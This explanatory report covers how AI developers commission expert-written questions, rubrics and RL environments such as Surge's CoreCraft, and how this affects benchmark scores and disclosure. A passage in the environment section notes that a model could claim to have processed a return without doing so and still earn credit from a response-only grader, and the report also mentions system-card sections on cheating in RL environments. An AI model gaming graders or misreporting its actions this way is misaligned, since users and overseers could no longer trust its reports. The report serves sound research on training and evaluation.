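# Expert-written data and reinforcement learning environments as an input to AI benchmark gains

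## What the input is and why it is hard to see

Developers of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, train them mostly on text that people wrote for other reasons, such as web pages, reference works and computer code. Developers commission a much smaller part. They pay physicians, lawyers, mathematicians and programmers to write questions, reference answers, grading criteria and worked reasoning. They also pay companies to build copies of ordinary office software in which a model can practise a job. The written material is usually called expert-written data, and the software copies are usually called reinforcement learning (RL) environments. Both can raise a model's score on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. It is hard to say how much of any given rise they explain, partly because developers publish little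 about what they buy.

### How developers train a model, and where paid work enters

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model processes a very large general corpus. The training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to whatever token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the text alone came to more than 10 trillion tokens, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Even a million paid, specialist-written items of 2,000 tokens each would come to only 2 billion tokens, or 0.02 per cent of 10 trillion.

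Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses a smaller, selected mixture of data, heavy in mathematics, code and worked solutions. Some purchased work enters this mixture indirectly. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, found that laboratories reuse successful attempts from RL environments as mid-training text.

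In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers or actions, and specialists' work directly supplies those examples. An example may be a reference answer (the specialist's own solution), a reasoning trace (a written record of the steps that lead to an answer) or a recording of someone doing a job on a computer.

In RL, by contrast, the model produces its own attempts at a task. A grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. People supply the task, the grader and the environment in which the model works. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the model must build a pivot table of revenue by region from a raw dataset. The environment is a copy of a spreadsheet program, including the files in it and the actions the model can take. One complete attempt, from the opening instruction to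 the last action, is called a rollout. The grader is a program that compares the finished table with a reference solution. For work with no single right result, such as a legal memo, the grader is often a second model that checks the answer against a rubric, a list of separately checkable criteria.

Post-training, in the broad sense, is all training after pretraining on a general corpus. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI pretrained the model on a general corpus, then post-trained it on various tasks, tool use and demonstrations of correct refusals. Post-training can also continue after a model is released. In September 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said Gemini 4 was in the early phase of post-training and indicated that Google preferred to release a version after a first round and keep moving quickly from there, according to the Chinese outlet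 观点新媒体's *谷歌拟年底前推出Gemini 4 已进入后训练早期阶段* (2026). Successive releases can therefore share a pretrained model and differ mainly in their post-training, which is where developers use most of the material they buy.

### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark task, like a training task, has an instruction, a grader and often an environment. The usual headline figure is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. Testers often run each task several times to reduce noise. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts at each task, pass@1 is the average of c/n over all tasks. The result also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and manages its attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a score of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. That score measures how a particular model performed on those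 problems in a particular harness, so calling the model "good at mathematics" is an inference from that result.

A benchmark score is better evidence of a model's ability on other tasks when the model's training data was unrelated to the benchmark. The familiar problem is contamination, where the benchmark's own items or answers get into the training data. Targeting is harder to detect. Someone writes new items that resemble the benchmark's tasks without using any of the originals, so a search for copied questions finds nothing. The model may well learn something useful from these items, but its score becomes weaker evidence of how it will do on tasks that nobody prepared it for.

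The same suppliers also serve both training and testing. Barber and Denain list benchmarking as one use of a purchased environment, and an employee of one start-up told them that requests for RL outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one.

### From ranking answers to simulating offices

Around 2022, the typical paid task was to rank a model's answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained partly on contractors' rankings of several of its answers to the same prompt. The format is still used in Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, where each example is a prompt with two responses, one marked as preferred and one as dispreferred, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Such data is good for teaching a model to follow instructions and keep a suitable tone. It is weaker for teaching correctness, because a person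 can prefer a wrong answer, and on a hard enough question most people cannot tell that it is wrong.

OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, by RL on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could verify. Barber and Denain date the present wave of RL from that model. They cite Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who observed that models trained across many verifiable tasks spontaneously develop strategies that look to people like reasoning. A laboratory could now get a more capable model by using computing power to train on difficult problems with checkable answers, so specialists who could write such problems became valuable. Mathematics was an easy place to start because a problem and its answer usually need no simulated setting, and coding was too because code comes with its own tests.

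Since 2025 demand has spread to office work. Barber and Denain's interviewees described copies of Slack, Airbnb, a Bloomberg terminal and the customer database Salesforce, with tasks such as filing an expense report or finding the growth rates of a list of companies. Data vendors used to sell AI developers mostly human-labelled data, and several now sell environments too. By the autumn of 2026 this kind of preparation had become a selling point. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* quotes OpenAI on the model's "targeted training for professional environments".

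### Millidge's argument about "algorithmic" progress

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that forecasters have been filing most of this work under the wrong heading. His target was a piece of bookkeeping. People who forecast AI progress commonly divide it into two factors, which one can write as

E = C × A

where E is the total improvement between two models, C is the growth in the computing power that went into training, and A is everything else. Forecasters express A as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. Suppose a new model performs as well as an old-style model would with 100 times the compute, and its developer used only 10 times as much. Then A is 10. Nobody observes A directly; it is what remains after dividing by C. Its customary name is "algorithmic progress", which suggests cleverer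 training methods and better network designs.

Millidge objects that the name presupposes what is in the remainder. He would treat compute, algorithms and data as three separate terms. He finds few algorithms that made a large difference. The main ones are RL on verifiable tasks and the discovery of how to do mid-training, and both depend heavily on having the right datasets. The others are refinements, including a normalisation step inside the attention mechanism, better ways of dividing a network into specialised parts, and perhaps a newer optimiser called Muon. He judges that better data matters far more than nearly all of them.

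He calls data "better" when it is closer to the tasks that developers want a model to perform, which are often the tasks that benchmarks measure. He expects that a model of GPT-4's size trained on the kind of data behind GPT-3, expanded to the necessary volume, would do substantially worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark. But no laboratory has released such a model, and probably none has trained one, so the public sees only models in which size and data improved together, and credits size for the gains.

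As a real example, Millidge compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Qwen3, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. He says their architectures and training set-ups are practically identical, yet Qwen3 is far better on benchmarks. Closing the gap by training on more text like Llama 2's would take many orders of magnitude more compute. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on a great many tasks in mathematics, code and multiple-choice knowledge, written mainly by models. Millidge likens the result to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century, because a pupil who has practised the same type of question for years will beat an equally gifted pupil who hasn't. He adds that the training data for frontier models also includes questions, answers and reasoning written by paid specialists, close replicas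 of popular websites, and recordings of people using them.

The Qwen3 comparison is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of better data. As Millidge grants, Qwen3's dataset was larger as well as better matched to the tests, and training a model of a given size on more text takes more compute. Alibaba also used the newer RL methods, which Millidge himself counts as algorithmic improvements. And if much of the difference comes from synthetic tasks, he could be right about data even though paid specialists account for only a modest part of the difference.

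He acknowledges that his argument rests on experience in the field, not detailed measurements. He describes an experiment that would settle the matter, which is to train a 2022 design and a 2025 design on both 2022 data and 2025 data, with compute held fixed, and see which change matters more. (Attempts to measure the split give answers that depend a good deal on whether one looks at next-token prediction or benchmark scores.) He also thinks that true algorithmic change had begun to contribute more by 2025, as RL finally worked and large laboratories adopted new architectures. His argument is still a serious one, because algorithmic progress is estimated as a residual, which doesn't separate its causes. An estimate based on benchmark scores therefore includes the effect of purchased data without identifying it.

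### What developers disclose

Some of the secrecy is commercial. A laboratory's orders would show its rivals which skills it is trying to add, and Barber and Denain cite confidentiality as one reason laboratories build environments in-house. Laboratories also pay a premium for exclusive rights. Even the sellers may not know how their work is used. When the interviewers asked one founder whether customers were using environments for RL or to produce examples for imitation, the founder thought that would be "pretty hard to answer".

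System cards, the long reports that developers publish with a new model, reveal little about this input. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.1, describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public internet information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. A short passage on crowd workers lists their jobs as preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour), which is roughly the work they did in 2022. Neither passage mentions specialists who write problems or rubrics, although the card has separate sections on computer-use environments and on cheating in RL environments. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports no meaningful differences in the training section.

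Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using a template from the European Commission. The duty has applied since August 2025, but providers were slow to comply. Four months later, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summary from OpenAI, Google or the French developer Mistral. When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* counted 20 summaries that had still not been published.

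*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template's stated aim as transparency that helps people exercise their rights, especially in copyright and data protection. The template is less suited to readers who want to interpret a benchmark. Providers report the size of their training data in three broad bands for each medium, and the top band for text covers anything above 10 trillion tokens. They then describe the data under headings for public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and "other sources", and answer questions about copyright opt-outs and illegal content. Commissioned expert work has no heading of its own. *What is the Content Training Summary Template?* (ISMS.online) notes that the Commission also made allowance for trade secrets.

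Under "other sources", OpenAI says that it and its vendors create data to improve its models on a wide variety of tasks. Its example is data representing real-world knowledge work, made by "experienced professionals". This confirms that the input exists, but OpenAI says little else about it. OpenAI doesn't name any of the vendors, though under synthetic data it names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as three of the models that generated the data.

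Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, the generation before Gemini 4. Google lists educational materials, scientific reasoning and mathematics as subjects of its private third-party datasets, none of which are publicly known. Under "other sources", it lists data that comes "directly from its workforce". A reader cannot tell from either description whether a chemist wrote test-like problems to order or Google bought an existing archive of textbooks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers Gemini 4, devotes about one of its more than ninety pages to model training.

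From these summaries and the training sections of Anthropic's cards, an outsider cannot learn:

- how many expert-written items, tasks or environments a developer bought or made, or what it spent on them;
- who supplied them, and whether the same people also build benchmarks;
- how the material divides between fields, beyond a few words such as "mathematics" or "knowledge work";
- whether it went into mid-training, supervised fine-tuning or RL, and how many rollouts the model made on it;
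- whether anyone designed the tasks to resemble a particular benchmark;
- what the developer added between one release and the next.

The last gap matters most to someone comparing two versions of a model. OpenAI wrote its summary to cover GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", which would include GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. Providers that train a model further after launch must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Until OpenAI updates its summary, the same two sentences about vendors and professionals describe the model before and after any rise in its scores.

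## How experts write questions, answers and grading criteria

OpenAI's summary doesn't describe what its "experienced professionals" do, but other documents describe this kind of work in detail. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built a benchmark from 1,320 tasks collected from people in 44 occupations. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 480 tasks that investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote for Mercor, a data vendor. Vendors make training tasks in much the same way. In a talk published by Sequoia Capital as *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that the same prompts and grading criteria can be used for testing or training. Foody sells these tasks, so his account is more reliable on how they are made than on how good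 they are.

### What the experts hand over

Developers buy five main kinds of written material, and each suits a different sort of training.

| Product | What the expert supplies | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question with a checkable answer | A problem and the number, phrase or choice that settles it | RL in mathematics, science and finance, because a program can mark any number of attempts | Excludes work with no single right result; a lucky guess gets full marks |
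| Imitation example | A reference answer or a recording of the job | Supervised fine-tuning on formats, tools and professional conventions | Shows one good route and no bad ones |
| Reasoning trace | The steps that lead to the answer | Teaching a method that the model does not try by itself | Slow to write; people tidy up how they really got there |
| Rubric | Criteria that a grader can mark true or false | RL on memos, spreadsheets and slide decks | Omits whatever its writer did not think of |
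| Preference judgement | A choice between two answers | Tone, layout and general usefulness | Experts often disagree |

Laboratories choose between imitation and RL partly for practical reasons. Imitation needs one good attempt at a task, while RL needs several attempts of differing quality and a grader that can tell them apart. Barber and Denain heard that laboratories therefore favour imitation where good attempts are easy to produce and hard to grade. One founder told them that laboratories behind the leaders also tend to favour imitation, because a large RL pipeline is difficult to build.

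For GDPval, OpenAI asked professionals to compare pieces of finished work without telling them whether a person or a model had made each one. Each comparison took over an hour. Pairs of graders agreed 71 per cent of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. Picking winners at random would give 50 per cent. Rubrics leave less room for disagreement because graders check one fact at a time, which is a large part of their appeal for training.

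### Choosing the task and the writer

A developer gains little from tasks that its model already does well, so task writing usually starts from something the model does badly. GDPval's graders had to justify their rankings, and Patwardhan and colleagues used those justifications to classify why each model lost. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost most often because they did not follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. A developer can use a breakdown like this fairly directly to decide what training data to order next.

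The skill a task tests also has to be valuable. To choose GDPval's occupations, OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US output, then picked the occupations with the largest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. Mercor surveyed 227 professionals about how they spend their time before anyone wrote a task for APEX-Agents. Lawyers, for example, said they spend a quarter of their core working time on research, and 47 of the benchmark's 160 legal tasks are legal research.

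OpenAI has since sought tasks from a wider range of fields. Under Project Stagecraft, which the vendor Handshake AI runs for OpenAI, freelancers write tasks in fields such as animal husbandry, music composition and commercial flying, according to project documents that Business Insider (2026) obtained. Digital Today put the number of freelancers at 3,000 to 4,000.

Selection of experts can be strict. GDPval's experts needed at least four years of experience in their occupation, and averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) describes the hiring for Project Mercury, in which more than 100 former investment bankers built financial models for OpenAI. Applicants talked to a chatbot for about 20 minutes,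 then took a test on financial statements and another on modelling, with almost no human contact. Mercor's interviews are similar. Contrary Research adds that candidates may retake them up to three times and that some roles require a written exercise with rubrics.

That exercise tests whether an expert can write good questions, which a CV can't show. A good banker may write a vague question, or one that any current model answers at once. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted people who knew a field well and had long experience of prompting models, and one thought the best candidates had already made benchmarks that people use. The founder of one environment start-up said that finding experts was not that hard, but managing them and checking their work was.

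### Where the material comes from

Experts can draw the documents for a task from their own past work. According to WIRED's *OpenAI Is Asking Contractors to Upload Work From Past Jobs*, OpenAI and Handshake AI asked contractors for real assignments from current or former workplaces and left it to them to remove confidential details. Each submission paired a manager's or colleague's original request with the spreadsheet, slide deck or other file that the contractor produced in response, according to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment*. Contractors could also submit invented examples if these were realistic. WIRED described the purpose as evaluation. Project Stagecraft, whose tasks are used for training, has nearly the same format, with a "job persona", a request phrased as if to a colleague, reference files and a deliverable.

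Files from real work contain mess and odd conventions that are hard to fake. But they may belong to a former employer, and the contractor who decides what to remove from them is also paid to submit them.

For APEX-Agents, Mercor had professionals act out projects. Experts wrote a project scenario based on their own experience, such as a consulting firm planning a wellness company's expansion abroad. A team then took roles as partner, associate or analyst, with one expert playing the customer, and spent five to ten days carrying out the project. They sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slides from scratch. The 33 resulting project folders held an average of 166 files each. Most of the companies were fictional, and the scenarios involving real ones were invented.

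Other professionals could then write between 8 and 20 tasks for each folder, all answerable from the files alone. The model replies with a message in 422 of the 480 tasks and must create or edit a file in the other 58. One of the shorter tasks is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from the annual accounts.

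### A valuation task from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory notices that its model does valuation arithmetic well but misses facts that sit in a different file. It asks for tasks that target this weakness, and a former mergers banker writes one about a fictional company, Halden Tools. The task folder contains a three-year forecast, a balance sheet and a share plan for managers. In the prompt, the banker asks for a one-page note to the board saying what Halden is worth per share and whether an offer of £9.50 is above or below that. The banker specifies a 10 per cent discount rate and growth of 2 per cent a year after the forecast ends, and also asks for a second estimate of the value of the whole business at an 11 per cent discount rate.

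The banker writes the reference answer first. The forecast shows free cash flow of £40 million, £44 million and £48 million, so the business is worth

40/1.1 + 44/1.1² + 48/1.1³ + [48 × 1.02 / (0.10 − 0.02)]/1.1³ = £568.6 million

where the last term covers every year after the third. Halden owes £150 million and holds £30 million in cash, which leaves £448.6 million for shareholders. The balance sheet lists 45 million shares, but the share plan gives managers 5 million more if the company is sold. Dividing by 50 million gives £8.97 a share, and the offer is above it.

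Next comes a short explanation of why 50 million is the right number, since a reviewer who skipped the share plan would otherwise mark the answer wrong. Expanded to cover every step, with the checks and false starts left in, the same explanation could serve as a reasoning trace. The rubric has six lines:

1. States that the business is worth £568.6 million at a 10 per cent discount rate (accept £568 million to £569 million).
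2. Deducts net debt of £120 million.
3. Divides by 50 million shares, including the 5 million due to managers.
4. States a value of £8.97 per share (accept a difference of 2p).
5. Concludes that the £9.50 offer is above the estimated value.
6. States that the business is worth £504.6 million at an 11 per cent discount rate (accept £504 million to £505 million).

Suppose a model overlooks the share plan. It divides by 45 million, gets £9.97 and advises the board that the offer is too low. Its note meets lines 1, 2 and 6 and fails the other three. It scores 50 per cent if the score is the proportion of criteria met, and zero if an answer must meet all of them.

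APEX-Agents uses the strict rule for its headline score. Vidgen and colleagues told their experts to include only criteria essential to completing the task, so a model that misses one fails the task. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the eight models tested for the paper, passed 24.0 per cent of tasks in a single attempt but met an average of 39.5 per cent of the criteria per task. A reader comparing two reports therefore needs to know which measure each uses.

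For training, the share of criteria met can be more useful because it rewards partial progress, as the paper points out. The Halden note illustrates the drawback. Advice that would lead the board to refuse a good offer gets half marks, and a single oversight loses three lines because lines 4 and 5 depend on line 3. The banker could give line 5 more weight, or merge lines 3 to 5 into one. But with a merged line, a model that found the share plan and then got the final division wrong would get no credit for that line, leaving less partial progress to reward in training.

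A rubric can also reward the wrong things. If lines 3 and 4 were "sets out its assumptions in a clear table" and "is concise and professional in tone", the same bad advice could score 5/6. Such lines are tempting because they are easy to write and fit any task.

Presentation matters in these jobs. Project Mercury's bankers had to follow the industry's conventions down to margin sizes and italics for percentages, and GDPval's graders considered style and layout as well as accuracy. But presentation can change a score substantially without any change in what a model knows. OpenAI wrote a general prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work, particularly the layout of its files. The prompt eliminated stray black squares that had appeared in over half of the model's PDFs, and GPT-5's win rate against human professionals rose by 5 percentage points. Some of that rise may have come from better checking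 of the content.

### Having a second expert solve it blind

The expert who writes a task knows what it is supposed to mean, so they are a poor judge of whether the prompt is clear. A second expert therefore attempts the task with the same files, without seeing the answer.

In the Halden case, the second banker might well calculate £9.53. Many valuations assume that cash arrives evenly through the year and discount it from mid-year, whereas the author discounted from year end. Both methods are accepted, but the offer is slightly too low by the second banker's figure. If nobody caught the discrepancy, training would penalise a model for a sound answer. The author fixes this by stating in the prompt that cash arrives at year end.

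Repairs like that make a task fairer but less like office work, where nobody supplies the missing information. GDPval's prompts give the full context of each task, which Patwardhan and colleagues list as a limitation of the benchmark. They found that models did worse when the prompt left context out. They also excluded tasks that depend on proprietary software or on talking to other people. Foody said most people he asks estimate that 60 or 70 per cent of their tasks involve others. Because results must be checkable, expert-written tasks tend to cover the well-specified part of a job, and this bias affects both benchmark and training tasks.

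Blind solving is slow for GDPval, whose tasks take a professional seven hours on average, so OpenAI relied mainly on review. Its models first screened each submission for missing files or work that looked too simple, though the experts could ignore the flags. A generalist then checked the task against the project's rules, someone from the same occupation judged whether a colleague could complete it from the context provided, and a third reviewer worked with the author until the task was good enough. Each task had at least three human reviews, and five on average. OpenAI promoted most of its reviewers from among the best task writers. Project Stagecraft reportedly has a similar process, with two reviews at Handshake AI and a third at OpenAI, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026). Project Mercury's contractors were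 expected to submit one financial model a week and correct any problems a reviewer found before OpenAI used their work.

Mercor had experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks do 96 of them from scratch, a fifth of the benchmark. They found a minor problem with the prompt, the rubric or the accompanying information in 10 per cent. Mercor fixed these and applied the corrections across the rest of the set. The tasks had already been through several rounds of review by well-qualified people, so the 10 per cent is a useful but rough measure of what reviewers can miss by only reading the tasks. With a sample of 96, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 18 per cent. The exercise also showed that experts had overestimated how long these tasks would take. The estimates averaged 1.70 hours, and the work took an average of 1.37.

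The 10 per cent rate comes from a showpiece that Mercor was about to publish. Private training sets don't get that outside scrutiny, and Barber and Denain's interviewees said the industry's main bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing more. It would be unsafe to assume that the rate is lower in private sets.

### Filtering by how often models succeed

The last step is to run a current model on the task many times. If every attempt gets the same score, the model can't learn from the task through RL, which works by comparing better attempts with worse ones. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has a 73 per cent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, compared with 15 per cent in 8, which explains the threshold. Foody's ideal task is one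 that the model fails on a single try but gets right once or twice in 16.

One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model's success rate reaches about 70 per cent. Some buyers also keep a few tasks that the model has never solved, since it may solve them later in training. A success rate of zero can mean that the task is hard or that the reference answer is wrong. If a second expert can solve the task blind, that rules out the worst faults.

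Sample attempts also test the rubric. Mercor scores ten attempts by the model that a customer wants to improve, then uses people and automated checks to see whether the scores match the quality of the work. An author who imagined two or three ways of valuing Halden may discover a fourth in these attempts. For APEX-Agents, experts marked 747 criteria by hand, and the grading model agreed with them on 98.5 per cent. It wrongly rejected 1.9 per cent of the criteria that an answer had met. On a task with four criteria, that rate would fail about 7 per cent of fully correct answers if the errors were independent. High agreement shows only that the grader applies the rubric as written, and agreement could be just as high on a rubric full of criteria about tone.

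When writers look for tasks that one model fails, a newer model that fails at different tasks can score higher on the benchmark without being better at the job. Writers for APEX-Agents could test their drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and revise them in response. Those three models each passed 18.3 or 18.4 per cent of the finished tasks. The two highest scorers, Gemini 3 Flash at 24.0 per cent and GPT-5.2 at 23.0 per cent, were outside this group. Their higher scores may have other causes. GPT-5.2 is a later model than GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Flash used about eight times as many tokens per attempt as Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 was also outside the group, and it scored only 15.2 per cent.

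### When a model writes the item

Barber and Denain quote a researcher at a smaller laboratory on the difficulty of supervising contractors: "How do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?" A contractor under time pressure to write a question that the best models can't answer has an obvious temptation to ask one of those models for help.

The rules are also less clear-cut than a ban on using models. Foody said that experts should use models to fill a project folder with plausible emails and documents, and that an assistant that helps an expert follow a model's attempt speeds up rubric-writing. He objects to letting a model set the criteria for its own mistakes, where he thinks it might get half of them wrong. That figure is a round number from someone with a product to sell, but the reasoning is sound. A model that overlooked Halden's share plan when answering would probably overlook it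 again when writing the rubric, and line 3 would wrongly specify 45 million shares.

The usual checks do little to catch this fault. If the second expert also consults a chatbot, the two answers may agree because both came from similar models. The success rate will also look normal, since the model in training tends to make the same mistake and the rubric now rewards it. Someone has to read the share plan itself to catch the error.

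## How an RL environment is built and used in training

To train a model on work like customer support, developers need software that responds to each action, because issuing a refund changes the order record, the stock count and what the customer needs to hear next. The software must also reset so that the model can try again. A model can value Halden Tools without such software, by reading a folder and writing a note.

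### The parts of an environment

An environment and its tasks have five parts between them:

- a starting state, meaning the files, database records or web pages as they stand before the model acts;
- tools, the actions open to the model, such as searching orders or editing a file;
- a task prompt, which tells the model what to achieve;
- a grader, which scores the result;
- a reset, which restores the starting state for the next rollout.

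Jiaxin Zhang's *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (2026) gives much the same list, but with the harness in place of the reset. Training depends on the reset. Without it, one rollout could refund an order and the next could find it already refunded, and the difference between their scores wouldn't show which approach was better.

### Building CoreCraft

*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment that the authors' employer, the data vendor Surge AI, built and sells. In it, the model works in customer support at Corecraft Computers, a fictional online retailer of PC parts.

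The starting state is a database of more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including customers, orders, products, support tickets, warranty policies, promotions and stock levels. The records refer to one another, so answering one customer's question can involve looking up an order, then a product, then the rules on which parts fit together, then the warranty. Some records are incomplete and some timestamps conflict, as in a real company's data. Surge added records to allow varied and difficult tasks, rather than to make the database as large as possible.

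The model acts on this database through 23 tools. Some look things up, some change records (by processing a return, for example), and one checks whether PC parts are compatible. The tools can make a task hard. For example, one search returns at most ten results and gives no warning when there are more. When asked for every November order of a product, GPT-5.2 received ten, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the full list.

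Experts then write the tasks and rubrics. In one task, the model has to check a customer's PC order, fix any problems and give the new price. In a good attempt, the model retrieves the order and the catalogue, finds that the case doesn't fit the motherboard, recommends another case and recalculates the total. In another task, one rubric criterion is that the answer identifies the power supply as too weak for the graphics card.

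The grader is a second model, which reads the final response and marks each line as met or not. The reward is the number of lines met divided by the total. In tasks that change records, a model could tell the customer that it had processed a return without doing so, and a grader that reads only the response might give it credit. In another of Surge's collections, the graders are Python programs that inspect the files and records the model leaves behind. They catch such false claims, but only work for results that a program can check.

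Finally, Surge packs the records, tools, tasks and standing instructions into a Docker container, which bundles software with everything it needs to run. A developer can start any number of identical copies. Mehta and colleagues ran 16 rollouts of each task in separate containers, so a refund in one had no effect on the other 15. To reset the environment, a developer can discard the used container and start a new one.

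### Code repositories and cloned websites

CoreCraft's builders had to invent a company. Coding environments need much less invention, and website copies need a different kind of work.

| Part | CoreCraft | Code repository | Cloned website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Linked shop records | Source code from just before a bug fix | Copied pages with realistic listings |
| Tools | 23 functions for searching, updating and checking | Command line and file editor | Clicking and typing |
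| Prompt | A support request | A bug report | An errand, such as finding the cheapest flat |
| Grader | A model with an expert's rubric | The project's tests | Comparison with a known answer |
| Reset | New container | New container | Original data reloaded |

On an open-source software project, someone reports a bug, and a programmer submits a fix along with tests that show it works. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes how a program turns such a contribution into a training task. The program separates the fix from the tests and restores the code to its state before the fix. The bug report supplies the prompt, and the tests become the grader. The tests are valid only if they fail on the faulty code and pass on the code with the original fix.

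Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, adds two checks in its report on its *MiMo-V2.6* model family (2026). Tests of features that already worked must still pass after the fix, and every test must give the same result in all eight runs. Without the second check, a test that fails by chance could penalise good code.

The programmers who wrote these bug reports and tests weren't writing for a model, so some reports refer to private Slack discussions, and some tests pass only if the code repeats a spelling mistake from the original. The Qwen Team found that faulty tasks were much more common among those an internal model never solved than among those it usually solved. When the team removed faulty tasks before RL, results improved on two coding benchmarks and stayed about the same on a third.

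A cloned website takes more work to build but supports more tasks. Barber and Denain heard that one computer-use environment might serve hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one. In their Airbnb example, the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on given dates. It receives a structured text version of each page and responds by clicking and typing.

A copy takes more work to set up than the real site, but it keeps listings and prices fixed, so the correct answer stays the same. Some site owners also try to keep automated visitors out. Amazon has blocked most AI agents and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool. Quality is a problem with copies, though. A laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many such environments are useless and that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that they let a model write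 it with little checking.

### One training step

Developers use several RL algorithms. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is common in published research and simple enough to follow by hand. An older method, PPO, uses a second model to predict how well an attempt will score, and rewards the model being trained for beating that prediction. GRPO replaces the prediction with the average score of several attempts at the same task. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, expected the largest laboratories to keep using private variants of PPO, so GRPO serves here as an illustration of how such training works.

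The model makes n attempts at a task, and the grader gives them rewards r₁ to rₙ. The training program then computes an advantage for each attempt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the average reward in the group and s is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Programs also add a tiny constant to s, as in *MDP-GRPO* (2026), to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at the PC order, and two pass. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, m is 2/16 = 0.125 and s is 0.33. The advantage of each successful attempt is (1 − 0.125)/0.33 = 2.65, and that of each failure is −0.38. The training program adjusts the weights to make the two successful attempts more likely and the other 14 less likely. The advantage of a success is seven times the size of that of a failure, which lets the model learn from tasks it rarely gets right.

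Every action in a rollout gets the same advantage, as *ReMaRL* (2026) notes. If a successful rollout includes a pointless search, training makes that search more likely too. Over many groups, these effects should cancel out if pointless searches turn up about as often in failed rollouts. GRPO limits how far one update can shift the probability of any action, and developers can add a penalty for moving the model too far from an earlier version.

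If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, though the developer has still paid to run it. In each training step for MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi used 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts of 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. Its software filters out groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed. Rollouts took 43.8 per cent of the RL computing cost for the larger MiMo model, weight updates took almost exactly as much, and grading took the rest.

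### How hard a task should be

Suppose that a model passes a task with probability p and that its n attempts are independent. The chance of a group containing both passes and failures is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

where pⁿ is the chance that every attempt passes and (1 − p)ⁿ the chance that every attempt fails.

| Success rate (p) | Mixed group with 16 rollouts | Mixed group with 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
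| 0.5% | 8% | 27% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% | 81% | over 99% |
| 50% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 70% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 98% | 28% | 73% |

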